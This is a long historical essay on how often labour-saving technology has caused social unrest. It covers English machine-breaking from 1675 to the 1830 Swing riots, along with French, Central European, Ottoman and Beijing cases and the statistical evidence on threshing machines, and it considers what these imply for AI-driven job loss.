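# How often rapid technological change has caused social unrest, and what that implies for AI

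## What would it mean to say that technology caused unrest?

Economic historians have long argued over how societies respond when new technology changes how people earn a living. Much of the argument concerns labour-saving technology, which produces the same output with less human work. A threshing machine, for example, let a farmer separate grain from chaff with far fewer workers. Some workers who lost their living to such machines fought back. The best-known cases are from England, where textile workers called Luddites broke machinery between 1811 and 1816, and farm labourers known as the Swing rioters set fires and smashed threshing machines from 1830 to 1832.

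Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the subject. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) cites a survey in which the average American put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22%, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09. People who want to calm such fears usually turn to history. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called history a helpful guide and concluded from it that technology makes lives better. Wooldridge (2026), however, predicted in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* that anti-AI grievance would reshape global politics more than anything else in the coming years. *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argued that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently.

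### Three claims under one name

The reassuring view rests on the claim that societies absorb rapid technological change without serious or lasting disorder. This smooth-absorption claim has three versions, and writers often shift from one to another.

- Total employment recovers. In the long run the economy has as many jobs as before, or more.
- Displaced workers recover. The particular people who lost their work find something about as good.
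- Public order holds. The change goes through without serious strikes, riots or rebellion.

Good evidence supports the claim about total employment. According to The Economist, the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, a period that spans the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, concluded that machines did not put people out of work on a large scale in that period, although economists of the time feared they would.

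But the total number of jobs doesn't show what happened to the people who lost theirs. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, cite a study of British bootmaking, which mechanised in the nineteenth century. The trade lost about 150,000 jobs and gained about 142,000, a net loss of only about 8,000, but the bootmakers who lost the old jobs did not move into the new ones. Mokyr and colleagues acknowledge that, by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with what the new machines produced. They explain the recovery by pointing to the children of ruined handloom weavers, who could become engineers and telegraph operators, but this did little for the weavers themselves.

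Employment growth does not guarantee public order, because employment recovers over decades and a riot can start and finish in a week. Britain's workforce more than doubled in the same century that saw the Luddites and the Swing riots. Rising wages do not guarantee calm either. The Economist notes that riots in England were more frequent later in the 1800s, when real wages were growing strongly, than early in the century, when they were stagnant. People can also lose nearly everything and stay quiet, so hardship does not reliably lead to unrest.

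### Who holds which version

Schneider and Vipond describe how the versions get blurred. They looked at popular books on automation and found much the same brief history in many of them, usually straight after the introduction. In this account, nearly everyone is poor for thousands of years. In the late 1700s a run of inventions transforms Britain and later the rest of the world. Goods become cheap, some workers lose their jobs but new jobs appear, and by the middle of the nineteenth century most people are better off. The chapter generally stops there, without following the workers, families and places that took the losses. Policy reports cover history even more briefly. They cite a British commission on the future of work, which in 2017 called the past almost always the best guide to what might happen, and then covered technological and economic history since the seventeenth century in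 three short paragraphs. Schneider and Vipond also complain that most futurists and economists leave out the possibility of people resisting "at work, at the ballot box, or in the streets".

One of their examples is the 2019 employment outlook of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and here the criticism seems only half fair. The outlook's second chapter, *The future of work*, does contain the sentence they object to, that the net effects of major technological revolutions on employment "have been positive". But the OECD defended only this claim about total employment. In the same chapter, it conceded that the decline of certain industries had hurt many workers, and warned of deeper social divisions and growing discontent if governments did nothing.

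The Economist comes closest to holding all three. It argued that new technologies have never spread fast enough to leave large numbers of people unemployed for long, and that even when disruption is faster, workers "need not suffer". Its example is the mid-twentieth century, when employment at times shifted between industries or occupations more than twice as fast as today, and which many people remember for rising wages and unpolarised politics. Such memories are weak evidence about public order, and a count of strikes would be better. It treated the machine-breaking of the early nineteenth century differently, accepting that order broke down but doubting that machines were to blame.

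Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, is a more complicated case. Kulke (2026), in *The Optimistic Economist*, profiled him as someone who thinks the future looks bright, and he and his co-authors do hold that total employment recovers. Summarising their article for the London School of Economics business blog, they wrote of "largely failed predictions" of calamity, but called the costs to displaced people "real and far from negligible". They were more careful still about politics, and did not rule out that AI and robotics could bring turmoil on the scale that led to the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s. Mokyr told the American radio programme Marketplace (2025) that if technology improves and institutions do not, more and more power goes to people likely to abuse it.

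In *Rage against the Machines*, a statistical study of the Swing riots, Caprettini and Voth (2020) call unrest from technological unemployment "a rare event" so far, but they add in the same sentence that such calm "is not inevitable".

### From lost work to unrest

Protest ranges in severity from petitions through strikes, sabotage and riots to insurrection, meaning an organised attempt to overthrow the authorities by force. This order is rough, because a strike that shuts every mill in a county may disturb more lives than one night of sabotage.

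From here on, social unrest means collective action that disrupts public order or production. It includes mass strikes and blockades, but not petitions or a brief walkout at a single workshop. Sabotage, riots, insurrection and machine-breaking count when people act together. Machine-breaking is the deliberate destruction of machinery by workers, whether to stop the machine or to put pressure on its owner. The definition excludes votes and opinions, which need separate treatment. Wooldridge's prediction could therefore come true entirely through voting, without any unrest.

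This line leaves out some effective resistance. In 1589 William Lee developed a frame for knitting stockings and applied to the English crown for a patent. The hosiers' guilds lobbied against him, and the story goes that Elizabeth I turned him down because his invention would make beggars of her subjects. The guilds got what they wanted through lobbying, the mildest form of resistance. Caprettini and Voth count more severe forms: arson, looting, attacks on authorities and machine-breaking. Someone who included every strike over new equipment would find unrest much more common.

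Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or earnings by workers whose tasks a technology takes over. A weaver who keeps his loom but earns half as much for his cloth counts as displaced. Technological unemployment is a narrower term for a lasting lack of work that results from displacement. Schneider and Vipond observe that some researchers use it only when the unemployment rate of the whole economy changes, while others use it whenever particular workers lose their jobs, even if new jobs for other people offset the losses. The bootmakers are a clear case under the second definition but barely count under the first. This difference in definitions explains part of Schneider and Vipond's disagreement with Mokyr and colleagues, but not all of it, because Schneider and Vipond also think that some past job losses were large and lasting by any standard.

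The economist Albert Hirschman proposed in 1970 that people facing decline, in a firm or a country, can respond actively in two ways. They can leave for something better, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. Caprettini and Voth apply this to farm labourers, who could move to a town with work or attack the machines. They found fewer protests near manufacturing centres, where leaving was easier. Exit can also weaken the voice of those who stay, because the people most willing to leave are often the ones who would have led a protest. Some workers do neither, because they have nowhere to go and fear reprisals. Calm after displacement may therefore mean that workers found better jobs, or that they had no safe way to complain.

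### Four meanings of "caused"

Suppose the owner of the largest mill in a mill town installs a packing machine in March and dismisses forty packers. Bread prices rise over the summer. In October he announces a wage cut for everyone still working there. That night three hundred people, including the forty packers, gather at the gate. They demand the old wages back, break in and smash the packing machine.

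Whether technology caused this riot depends on what "caused" means.

| Role of the technology | Question to ask | Answer for the mill riot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grievance | Was the crowd protesting about the machine? | No, about wages |
| Trigger | Did the machine's arrival set the riot off? | No, the wage cut did |
| Contributing condition | Would a riot have been less likely, or smaller, without the machine? | Probably, since forty people in the crowd had lost their jobs to it |
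| Target | Did the crowd attack the machine? | Yes |

Two historians could agree on the facts of this riot and still disagree about whether to list it as technological unrest. It qualifies if they classify riots by whether the crowd broke machines, but not if they classify them by what the crowd demanded.

If technology was only the target of unrest, it hardly caused it. The crowd may have picked the packing machine because it was the most expensive thing the owner had. Mokyr and colleagues draw this distinction among the Luddites. In Lancashire, machines seem to have been "a convenient target" in a dispute with employers, while the wool-croppers of Yorkshire, who finished cloth by hand, clearly meant to slow mechanisation.

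The contributing condition is the hardest of the four to establish, and it probably matters most for forecasting. Nobody can rerun that October without the packing machine, but a researcher can compare many towns that had the machine with many that did not, and try to account for other differences between them. Finding another cause does not show that technology played no part. The Economist blames the hardship of the Industrial Revolution on politicians, because war and tariffs on imported grain drove up the price of food. That may well be right, but expensive food and lost work can both make a riot more likely. Caprettini and Voth list bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium among the causes of the 1830 riots, and still conclude that threshing machines contributed.

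### Three quantities and the choice of comparison

Even if everyone agreed on what "caused" means, "how often does technology cause unrest?" could refer to any of three numbers. Below, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given".

- The frequency of unrest after rapid change, P(unrest | rapid change). Take every episode of rapid technological change and ask what share of them unrest followed.
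- Technology's share of unrest, P(technology behind it | unrest). Take every episode of unrest and ask in what share technology played a part.
- The added risk, P(unrest | rapid change) − P(unrest | no rapid change). Compare places or periods that had the change with similar ones that did not. Dividing one probability by the other gives the same comparison as a ratio.

We can't calculate any of these from a history of famous machine riots. Such a history leaves out the technological changes that caused no unrest, which we need to calculate the frequency, and the riots over bread or taxes, which we need to calculate technology's share of unrest. The Economist's comparison of riots early and late in the nineteenth century isn't enough either, because it doesn't separate riots by cause.

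Caprettini and Voth found that the probability of a riot was 13.6% in English and Welsh parishes without threshing machines and 26.1% in parishes with them, an added risk of 12.5 percentage points. These figures alone don't show whether the machines caused the difference. About three-quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot, so a technology can be associated with a large increase in risk even when most places that adopt it stay calm. Their remark about "a rare event" refers instead to how often unrest follows rapid change, for which they give no count.

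Forecasters call that frequency a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a defined set of comparable cases, known as the reference class. An insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old driver can use the accident rate of all drivers or of nineteen-year-olds. Both rates are correct, but they lead to very different premiums.

Sources disagree sharply about which past technological changes AI should be compared with. The Economist goes back to 1300 and cites the economist Robert Gordon's finding that income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year, from which it infers that technology has always destroyed jobs slowly. It also quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who held that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for technology that raises productivity while sharply cutting labour's share of income. Schneider and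 Vipond take nearly the opposite view, that the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1750 to 1850, may be the only real precedent for AI, because of its scale and because its inventors, like today's, set out to replace human labour. They think the digital technology that has spread since about 1970 mostly helped workers do their jobs, and that data from those decades could be misleading. Caprettini and Voth emphasise the pace and distribution of job losses. They argue that recent technologies displaced a small part of the workforce fairly gradually, whereas the Swing riots followed losses that were rapid and concentrated in particular regions.

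A forecaster also has to choose a unit of analysis, such as a country, a trade or a parish, and a time window, such as one year or twenty years after a machine arrives. If the window is long enough, some riot will follow almost every invention.

If the First Industrial Revolution is the only fair comparison, as Schneider and Vipond's choice suggests, the reference class has one member, and nobody can estimate a frequency from one case. The solution is to compare trades, counties and parishes within that revolution, because workers attacked machines in some of them and not in others.

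## When and where did workers attack machines?

English workers broke machines long before the Industrial Revolution. The first major case on record was in 1675, when silk weavers in Spitalfields, a poor district of London, rioted for four days and burned new looms. One man using these looms could do nearly as much work as twenty without them. In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, Carl Griffin traced English machine-breaking from that riot to 1830 and found that textile workers were the first to fight machinery collectively and kept it up the longest.

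The Spitalfields weavers attacked people as well as machines. In 1675 they rioted against a new machine. In 1719 they attacked people wearing printed calico, which competed with their silk, and in 1736 they attacked immigrants who worked below the going rate. In the 1760s they wrecked looms because employers were cutting their pay. Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, thought that the weavers wanted control over the market for their labour each time. A count of machine riots would include 1675 and the 1760s but leave out 1719 and 1736, although only the 1675 riot was about a new machine.

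Much eighteenth-century machine-breaking resembled the loom-breaking of the 1760s. London stocking-makers smashed knitting frames in the 1710s because masters were taking on too many apprentices. The frames had been in use for a century. At Exeter in 1717, 300 weavers broke looms and pulled down clothiers' houses in a dispute over piece rates. Miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise. In the late 1770s Parliament rejected a bill to regulate the wages and apprentices of framework knitters in the East Midlands. The knitters then sacked the houses of Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them, and destroyed about 300 of his frames.

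Spinning machines of the same period did replace hand work. A spinning jenny let one person spin many threads at once. Crowds around Blackburn and Bolton, in Lancashire, burned the first jennies in late 1768 and early 1769 and demolished the houses that held them. According to Griffin, this resistance was short-lived because the cotton industry grew fast enough to employ the displaced workers in other jobs. Larger, powered jennies met a more bitter response when they arrived in the late 1770s. A crowd attacked a mill at Birkacre owned by Richard Arkwright, the best-known of the cotton-spinning inventors. Two attackers were shot dead and a third drowned, but the crowd came back and destroyed the mill. In Somerset, protests in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of general use until the late 1780s.

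Workers resisted the same machine for longer in some regions than in others. Scribbling engines, which prepared wool for spinning, met some opposition in Yorkshire in the mid-1780s and then broad acceptance. Yorkshire journeymen did scribbling as one of several jobs in a clothier's workshop, so the engine took only part of their work. West Country scribblers did no other work, and they fought the engines hard from 1791 onwards.

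Cloth finishing was also specialist work, and among the most skilled in the industry. It came under threat from the gig mill, which raised the nap of woollen cloth, and the shearing frame, which cut the nap level. When two clothiers at Warminster in Wiltshire brought in gig mills in April 1802, their shearmen went on strike. The strike spread, and over the following months shearmen burned mills, hay-ricks and barns and attacked a new six-floor factory at Staverton. Some won higher wages for a time. Apart from the keenest innovators, clothiers did not adopt the two machines for several years.

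### The Luddites

Luddism began in the stocking trade around Nottingham in early 1811. Business had slowed, wages had fallen and food prices had risen sharply. Two years earlier, Parliament had repealed an old law that kept unapprenticed workers out of the woollen trades, after textile workers had campaigned to extend such protection.

In the first protests, in February, knitters in the village of Arnold removed a part called the jack-wire from their employers' frames and left the wires in local churches as leverage. They wanted better rates, payment in cash rather than goods, and an end to the hiring of untrained workers and the use of larger frames to make cheap, low-quality stockings. The employers did not give in, and on 11 March the knitters broke about 60 frames in one night. After a lull, the attacks resumed in the autumn and spread into Derbyshire and Leicestershire. The Luddites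 took their name from Ned Ludd, who supposedly smashed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779.

In Yorkshire the croppers, as shearmen were called there, began breaking shearing frames near Huddersfield in February 1812. By April they had reached Leeds, and within a fortnight most of the area's frames outside the largest mills were broken or out of use. On 9 April about 300 people wrecked a mill at Horbury. A few days later soldiers guarding William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds drove off another attack, and two Luddites died. The croppers then murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, and turned from breaking machines to raiding houses for weapons.

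Lancashire Luddism was harder to distinguish from other protests that spring. Power looms were the main target, but weavers, colliers and carters took part in food riots and loom-breaking within days of each other, and political radicals were active in the same towns.

The historian Jeff Horn, in Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, counts at least a hundred attacks in the Midlands, which destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 stocking frames, or 4%. He estimates the damage across all three regions at perhaps £100,000. Smaller waves of attacks followed in the Midlands until early 1817. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands at most, well under 1% of a textile workforce of up to a million. Most bands had fewer than a dozen members.

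The million is a poor denominator for some purposes, though, because it includes a great many spinners and weavers who weren't threatened by shearing frames or wide stocking frames. Croppers were a small trade, and a much larger share of them must have been involved. More people also approved of machine-breaking than took part in it. Nottingham's officials and leading hosiers put up £2,000 for rewards, yet Hobsbawm reports that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite.

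The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, a huge deployment for a domestic disturbance. Hobsbawm compared it with the force that the Duke of Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808, which numbered under 10,000. Writers often get this comparison wrong. Robert Skidelsky, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), used the troops Wellington had at the time of the Luddites, but by then his army was several times larger.

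In 1812, Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Skidelsky counts more than a hundred Luddites hanged or transported to Australia, and the historian George Rudé counts over thirty hanged in 1812 and 1813. The new penalty did not immediately stop machine-breaking in the Midlands, which continued into March 1812.

### Farm machines and power looms, 1816 to 1826

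Farm workers in East Anglia were the next to attack machines. About a third of a million soldiers and sailors left the forces in 1816 and 1817, as prices for farm goods collapsed, and work was scarce. On 17 April 1816 crowds near Colchester and at Gedding in Suffolk broke threshing machines, apparently without knowing of each other. The Gedding crowd also broke mole ploughs, which cut drainage channels through heavy soil with much less labour than digging.

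In May the protests moved into the market towns. Rioters at Brandon carried a banner reading "Bread or Blood". Crowds at Downham Market, Littleport and Ely demanded cheap flour and higher wages and looted shops, but did not break machines. The authorities hanged five men for the riots at Ely and Littleport and two for those at Downham Market. The heaviest punishments of 1816 therefore fell on people who were not on trial for machine-breaking, although historians usually list the year as a machine-breaking episode.

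The 1822 outbreak was smaller than the one in 1816, but it is a clearer test of whether machines caused unrest, because bread was much cheaper and food prices cannot explain it. Wages and poor relief had fallen further, however, and threshing machines had become much more common. Over four days in early March, labourers in south Norfolk destroyed or dismantled at least 20 threshing machines across a dozen or more parishes, until 250 special constables, most of them on horseback, stopped them. Courts tried nearly 120 men, almost all farm workers, and sentenced most of them to between a week and a year in prison. Two men, both veterans of Waterloo, were hanged for riot and for burning the stacks of a poor-law official.

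Some small farmers, as well as labourers, wanted threshing machines gone, because they could not afford them and had to compete with larger farmers who could. Griffin describes a farmer named Goose who bribed men to break one at Ditchingham.

In the cotton districts, too, merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them. Handloom weavers in Lancashire had been losing work to the looms, and in April 1826, during a slump that followed a financial crisis, they and their neighbours broke about 1,000 of them in three days of rioting in and around Accrington and Blackburn. This was as many machines as the Midlands Luddites had destroyed in a year, and power looms cost far more than stocking frames. The largest wave of machine-breaking came four years later, when the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines across southern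 England.

### France in 1789

The French outbreak was shorter but probably had more important effects on industry. A 1786 trade treaty with Britain had exposed French textile makers to British competition. They responded by buying or copying English spinning machines faster than ever before, during a recession. Many workers and some employers objected to this in the lists of grievances that communities drew up for the king in early 1789.

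Rouen, in Normandy, was the centre of the French cotton industry. On 14 July 1789, after three days of food riots in the city, 200 to 300 woollen workers from the nearby town of Darnetal crossed the Seine to the manufacturing suburb of Saint-Sever. Several hundred others joined them. They wrecked hundreds of jennies and carding machines, but only those that were English or built on the English model. The militia killed five of them. Crowds came back later in July and in August, September and October, and by the end they had destroyed more than 700 jennies in the area.

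A lawyer in Rouen thought that the October rioters had acted purely out of hatred for machines "that have deprived many workers of their jobs", but the arrests suggest that the summer crowds had broader motives. Of the 182 people arrested for machine-breaking, 53 (29%) worked in textiles. The largest single occupation was farm labourer, with 28, and 16 were soldiers. Horn concludes that machine-breaking in Normandy was inseparable from the wider revolt over food and political authority. The figures do not quite prove this, since a day labourer's wife and children may well have spun for a living, but people whose income was not threatened by the spinning jenny clearly took part.

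Workers in Saint-Étienne, a centre of metalworking, had a narrower grievance. Miners and artisans attacked new machinery and the foreign workers who had brought new techniques. In September a crowd of fork-makers burned the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had spent six years developing a way to stamp cutlery from sheet metal. The frightened town authorities sent the foreign workers home. In Troyes the same month, a hungry crowd murdered the mayor, who had been accused on placards of favouring machines, and broke several new cotton-spinning machines.

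Smaller incidents followed at Lille, Paris and Roanne. After 1791 French machine-breaking all but disappeared for more than twenty years.

### Central Europe, the Ottoman Empire and Beijing

Histories of machine-breaking often group together two revolts of June 1844, but only the second was mainly an attack on machines. In the Prussian province of Silesia, hand weavers in the villages of Peterswaldau and Langenbielau rose against the merchants who bought their cloth, because the merchants kept cutting what they paid. Machine-made cloth from elsewhere was helping to push prices down, but the weavers wanted better pay and mainly attacked the merchants' houses, stock and account books. Prussian troops shot eleven people dead. A couple of weeks later in Prague, calico printers whose employers had cut their wages went from factory to factory smashing the perrotine, a machine that did the work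 of several hand printers and was taking their work, until the army restored order.

Workers in other German-speaking towns also attacked machines. *Who Killed Ned Ludd?*, an article in the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate* that admires the machine-breakers, mentions spinners who razed mills at Schmölln and Crimmitschau, in and near Saxony, and workers who wrecked the Cockerill works at Eupen and Aachen.

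Women usually led the attacks on machines in the Ottoman Empire. In 1839 women at a textile factory in Slevne, now Sliven in Bulgaria, attacked new machines because they feared losing their jobs. Van Os reports that some scholars regard this as the first labour protest in Ottoman history. In 1851 women at Samokov, also in present-day Bulgaria, attacked a mechanical loom and stopped when they were promised that it would not be used again. The most violent case, according to Çatlak Zemin's *the machine breaker women workers in usak and the weaver looting*, came on 13 March 1908 at Uşak in western Anatolia. Uşak made carpets for export, and many households there lived by spinning the wool. A crowd of mostly women and children attacked three steam-powered spinning mills, carried off the wool and destroyed the engine rooms.

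The largest well-documented attack outside Europe took place in Beijing. David Strand's *Rickshaw Beijing* (1989) puts the number of rickshaw pullers in the city in the 1920s at 60,000, many of whom fell back on the work after losing another job. When a company began to build an electric tramway in the early 1920s, people argued mainly about what would happen to the pullers, and less about safety or tradition. A *Time* report from the period said the Chamber of Commerce had asked the government to cancel the contract because the trams would ruin thousands of pullers and were backed by foreign money. Strand adds that some members of the Chamber were on bad terms with the businessmen who held the company's shares.

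The rickshaw pullers did not riot until 22 October 1929, almost five years after the trams started running in 1924. Star (Christchurch)'s *Rickshaw Men Wreck 100 Trams* (1929), a news-agency report from the following day, described 100 wrecked tramcars, serious injuries to tramway staff and a city under martial law. Rioters also stopped motor cars, made the passengers get out and smashed "everything mechanical". The police could not control them, and soldiers had to clear the streets. The figure of 100 trams comes from a hurried cable and may be too high. The pullers had been competing with the trams for fares for years by then, but the struggle between factions in the city's young labour unions, which Strand describes in the lead-up to the riot, was more recent.

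### Were the machines the grievance?

Historians have read these episodes in three main ways, and each way produces a different count.

Hobsbawm called much early machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers wrecked an employer's property to force a concession, and a machine was often the most useful thing to wreck. Stocking knitters worked in scattered cottages on frames rented from the hosier, which made strikes hard to organise. Other people could also take over strikers' frames, but nobody could work on a broken one. Nottingham's town clerk wrote in 1814 that knitters who owned their frames could strike against a firm, but that if the firm rented out the frames, the knitters' best way to put pressure on it was to destroy them. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, adds that Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, which left workers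 few other options. The ban may have made matters worse, but it can't be the main explanation, since weavers were threatening to burn their employers' work in 1718.

Hobsbawm accepted that some workers attacked machines because the machines saved labour. He thought such resistance "surprisingly weak in practice", and listed only a few widespread cases, including the cloth-finishers, the farm labourers of 1830 and perhaps the power-loom riots of 1826. He left out the Midlands Luddites because, in his view, they were not fighting new machinery.

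Alessandro Nuvolari, an economist, argued in 2002 that the machine-breakers were trying to influence which machines their industries adopted. On this view, they accepted technology that left skilled workers in charge of their trade and fought technology that made skill unnecessary. The Lancashire crowds of 1778–80 fit this view well, since they spared jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. A letter that Yorkshire Luddites sent to the owner of some shearing frames in March 1812, quoted in Weekly Worker's *Humanity and technology*, fits it too. In it, they demanded that Parliament put down "all machinery hurtful to commonality" rather than all machinery.

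The best test of whether crowds were bargaining with employers or objecting to a machine or its use is whether they singled out particular owners or particular types of machine. There is evidence of both. Weekly Worker says that the Luddites protected some machines and smashed those of uncooperative employers. But at Bulwell, near Nottingham, on 10 November 1811, they forced their way into the house of a hosier named Hollingworth and lost a man to gunfire. They broke every wide frame there and left the standard ones alone. Wide frames let hosiers replace men with cheaper female labour. Later that month the Luddites began to break standard frames too, where employers ran them at reduced wages or with women. Hobsbawm's claim that new machinery had nothing to do with the attacks fits the spring of 1811 better than the autumn.

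If Nuvolari is right that workers fought over skill and control, a technology could cause unrest without reducing the number of jobs. Anyone who counted cases by looking only at large job losses would miss this kind of unrest.

Griffin agrees with Hobsbawm that machines were often targets in wage disputes, but emphasizes timing more. The main waves of English machine-breaking coincided with the financial crises of 1811 and 1826 and the depressions of 1816 and 1830. In many places, threshing machines had been in use for decades before anyone attacked them. In the terms used earlier, hard times were the trigger and the machines were at most a contributing condition.

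Hobsbawm argues that the delay arose because employers tended to bring in machines when business was good and workers could find other jobs, so opposition was weak. By the time a slump came, new workers were already running the machines, and the people they had displaced could do little except smash the machines. If he is right, researchers will usually find no unrest in the first year or two after a machine arrives, and they will blame nearly all the riots on the economy if they look only at what set off each one.

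The table sorts nine of the episodes by the part that technology played. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Episode | What the crowd broke | Main complaint | Role of technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spitalfields, 1675 | New looms | Looms replacing weavers | Grievance and target |
| Nottingham, late 1770s | Long-established frames | Pay and apprentices | Target only |
| Lancashire, 1778–80 | Large jennies, not small ones | Factory spinning | Grievance and target |
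| Rouen, 1789 | English-style spinning machines | Food, politics, lost spinning work | Contributing condition and target |
| Midlands, 1811–12 | Wide frames, then some standard ones | Pay, untrained labour, cheap goods | Disputed |
| Yorkshire, 1812 | Shearing frames | Loss of the croppers' trade | Grievance and target |
| Lancashire, 1826 | Power looms | Lack of work in a slump | Contributing condition and target |
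| Silesia, 1844 | Merchants' houses and stock | Falling piece rates | Contributing condition |
| Beijing, 1929 | Trams and motor cars | Lost fares | Grievance and target |

Counting only riots where the crowd was protesting about the machine leaves four of the nine cases, or five if the Midlands is included. Counting all riots where the crowd broke machines leaves every case except Silesia. Few people who argue about how often technology causes unrest specify which count they mean.

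### What governments did, and whether the machines spread

The British state sometimes sided with workers against their employers. When West Country weavers rioted over pay in 1726 and 1727, ministers blamed the clothiers for provoking them, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. By 1812 the government was responding to unrest with soldiers and executions. Horn links the change to the end of older laws on apprenticeship and wages, which left workers with fewer ways to appeal to the state and made employers more confident of its support.

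Horn's main argument compares Britain with France. Machine-breaking was more frequent in Britain and went on for far longer, but British manufacturers kept investing because they could rely on the army and the courts. James Hargreaves, who invented the jenny, moved to Nottingham after crowds in Lancashire broke his machines in the 1760s, even though Nottingham was known for machine-breaking. French manufacturers had watched crowds attack machines, tax offices and royal officials in the same week, and did not trust the new authorities to protect them. The authorities were nervous too. They punished some rioters, hanging several at Rouen, but gave way elsewhere. Troyes banned mechanised spinning after its riot, although this put at least 800 people out of work. Sauvade eventually moved his fork-making to another region, where it prospered. Horn says that most French mechanisation had to wait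 for the Consulate, Napoleon's government from 1799, and concludes that French crowds "largely got what they wanted", while English ones only sped up what they were trying to prevent.

The contrast is persuasive evidence of what manufacturers feared, but weaker evidence of how much that fear slowed them down. France in the 1790s also had war, inflation and the Terror, any of which would have discouraged a cotton-spinner from buying expensive equipment. Charles Ballot, who wrote the standard history of French mechanisation in the 1920s, did not think workers' hostility had been a serious obstacle. The best evidence for Horn's argument is local. In Troyes, for example, manufacturers told the National Assembly that they had stopped investing because crowds kept attacking the machines.

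English machine-breakers also achieved more than their reputation suggests. Most economic history textbooks ignore them or treat them as "an irritating and futile minor impediment", according to *Reinterpreting 'Luddism'* (2010). But a petition of 1816 confirms that the shearmen of Wiltshire kept gig mills and shearing frames out of Trowbridge until after the wars with France. The Somerset spinners delayed machinery for several years. Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers of 1830 were the most successful of all, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale, though he added that employers' own doubts about the machines may have played a part. These workers did not stop mechanisation nationally, but a delay of ten or fifteen years might cover most of the remaining working life of a shearman in his forties.

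Ottoman officials behaved differently from both. Bülbül and Özbay, who studied machine-breaking in the imperial archives, conclude that the state did not favour capital over labour. Foreign investors expected its support, and the empire badly needed their money, but officials considered public objections before deciding. The promise at Samokov in 1851 to stop using the loom fits this conclusion.

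These responses affect any count of unrest because they influence whether workers riot again. Workers lose their reason to riot if a government or an employer gives way and the machine is removed, and they may keep quiet, whatever they have lost, if the government hangs people. Both responses probably contributed to the twenty calm years in France after 1791, as did wartime labour shortages, so the calm is poor evidence that French workers had accepted machines. Sometimes employers gave way without a riot. Hobsbawm mentions a belief that manufacturers in Norwich never brought in certain machines because they feared how the city's weavers would react.

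## Did threshing machines cause the riots of 1830?

The Swing riots began at Elham, a village in Kent, on 24 August 1830 and spread across southern and eastern England that autumn. Crowds broke threshing machines, burned barns and ricks, demanded money from farmers and drove poor-relief officials out of their parishes. Farmers received threatening letters signed by the fictitious "Captain Swing", and many agreed to pay a minimum wage. By the end of 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, about four-fifths of them before May 1831. One person could write a letter or set fire to a rick, so not all of these incidents were collective action. The government responded slowly until a new ministry took office in November 1830. By December the authorities had arrested more than 2,000 people. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

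In winter, when farms had little other work for them, labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it loose with flails in the barn. They earned up to half of their winter income this way. A landowner from Canterbury described a parish without machines where threshing in 23 barns would keep at least 15 men busy until May. Caprettini and Voth estimate that a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times, though they had figures for only three water-powered machines. The machines created no skilled jobs for the men they replaced, because horses, women and boys could work them.

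Labourers objected to the machines early on. Griffin traces the first recorded threat against one to 1791 in Wimbledon, then a village outside London, after a farmer offered to thresh his neighbours' crops with his new machine.

But by 1830 farm labourers had plenty of other grievances. The harvest of 1829 had failed, the next one was poor, and the spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet. Enclosure, which turned common land into private fields, had taken away the grazing on which many families kept a cow or some sheep. Poor relief was under strain, and Irish migrants were competing for work. News came of revolutions in France and Belgium, and talks on electoral reform at home had failed. The parliamentary inquiry after the riots mainly blamed the poor laws. Later historians emphasised growing poverty, hostility to Irish workers or the machines. Tithes, the payments that farmers owed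 to the church, seem to have been a minor cause, since Caprettini and Voth found that only 2% of the incidents were protests about them.

In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He said someone will always throw a match, so what needs explaining is why the forest was dry. The comparison helps separate the causes of the riots' timing from the causes of their location. News from Paris reached the whole country within weeks, so it may explain why the riots came in 1830, but it can't easily explain why one village rioted and the next did not. Threshing machines had been used for decades with little unrest, so they don't explain the timing well, but they could still explain the location. Caprettini and Voth set out to test this.

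### Matching machines to riots

Nobody at the time kept a list of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth made one. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 and found 549 advertisements mentioning threshing machines, from 466 parishes. Nearly all of these advertised a machine or a farm that had one. Caprettini and Voth then added the machines listed in the Board of Agriculture's county farm surveys. They took their data on the riots from a database that a historical research society had compiled from court records and newspapers.

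The resulting sample covers 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. About 5% had a recorded machine, and about 14% had at least one riot. The riot probabilities given earlier are 26.1% for parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% for all the others.

Some parishes with no recorded threshing machine probably had one. Crowds attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. The other 284 count as parishes without a machine unless the farm surveys listed one there. They could make up nearly a quarter of the rioting parishes with no recorded machine, so the riot rate in parishes that really had no machine was probably lower than 13.6%.

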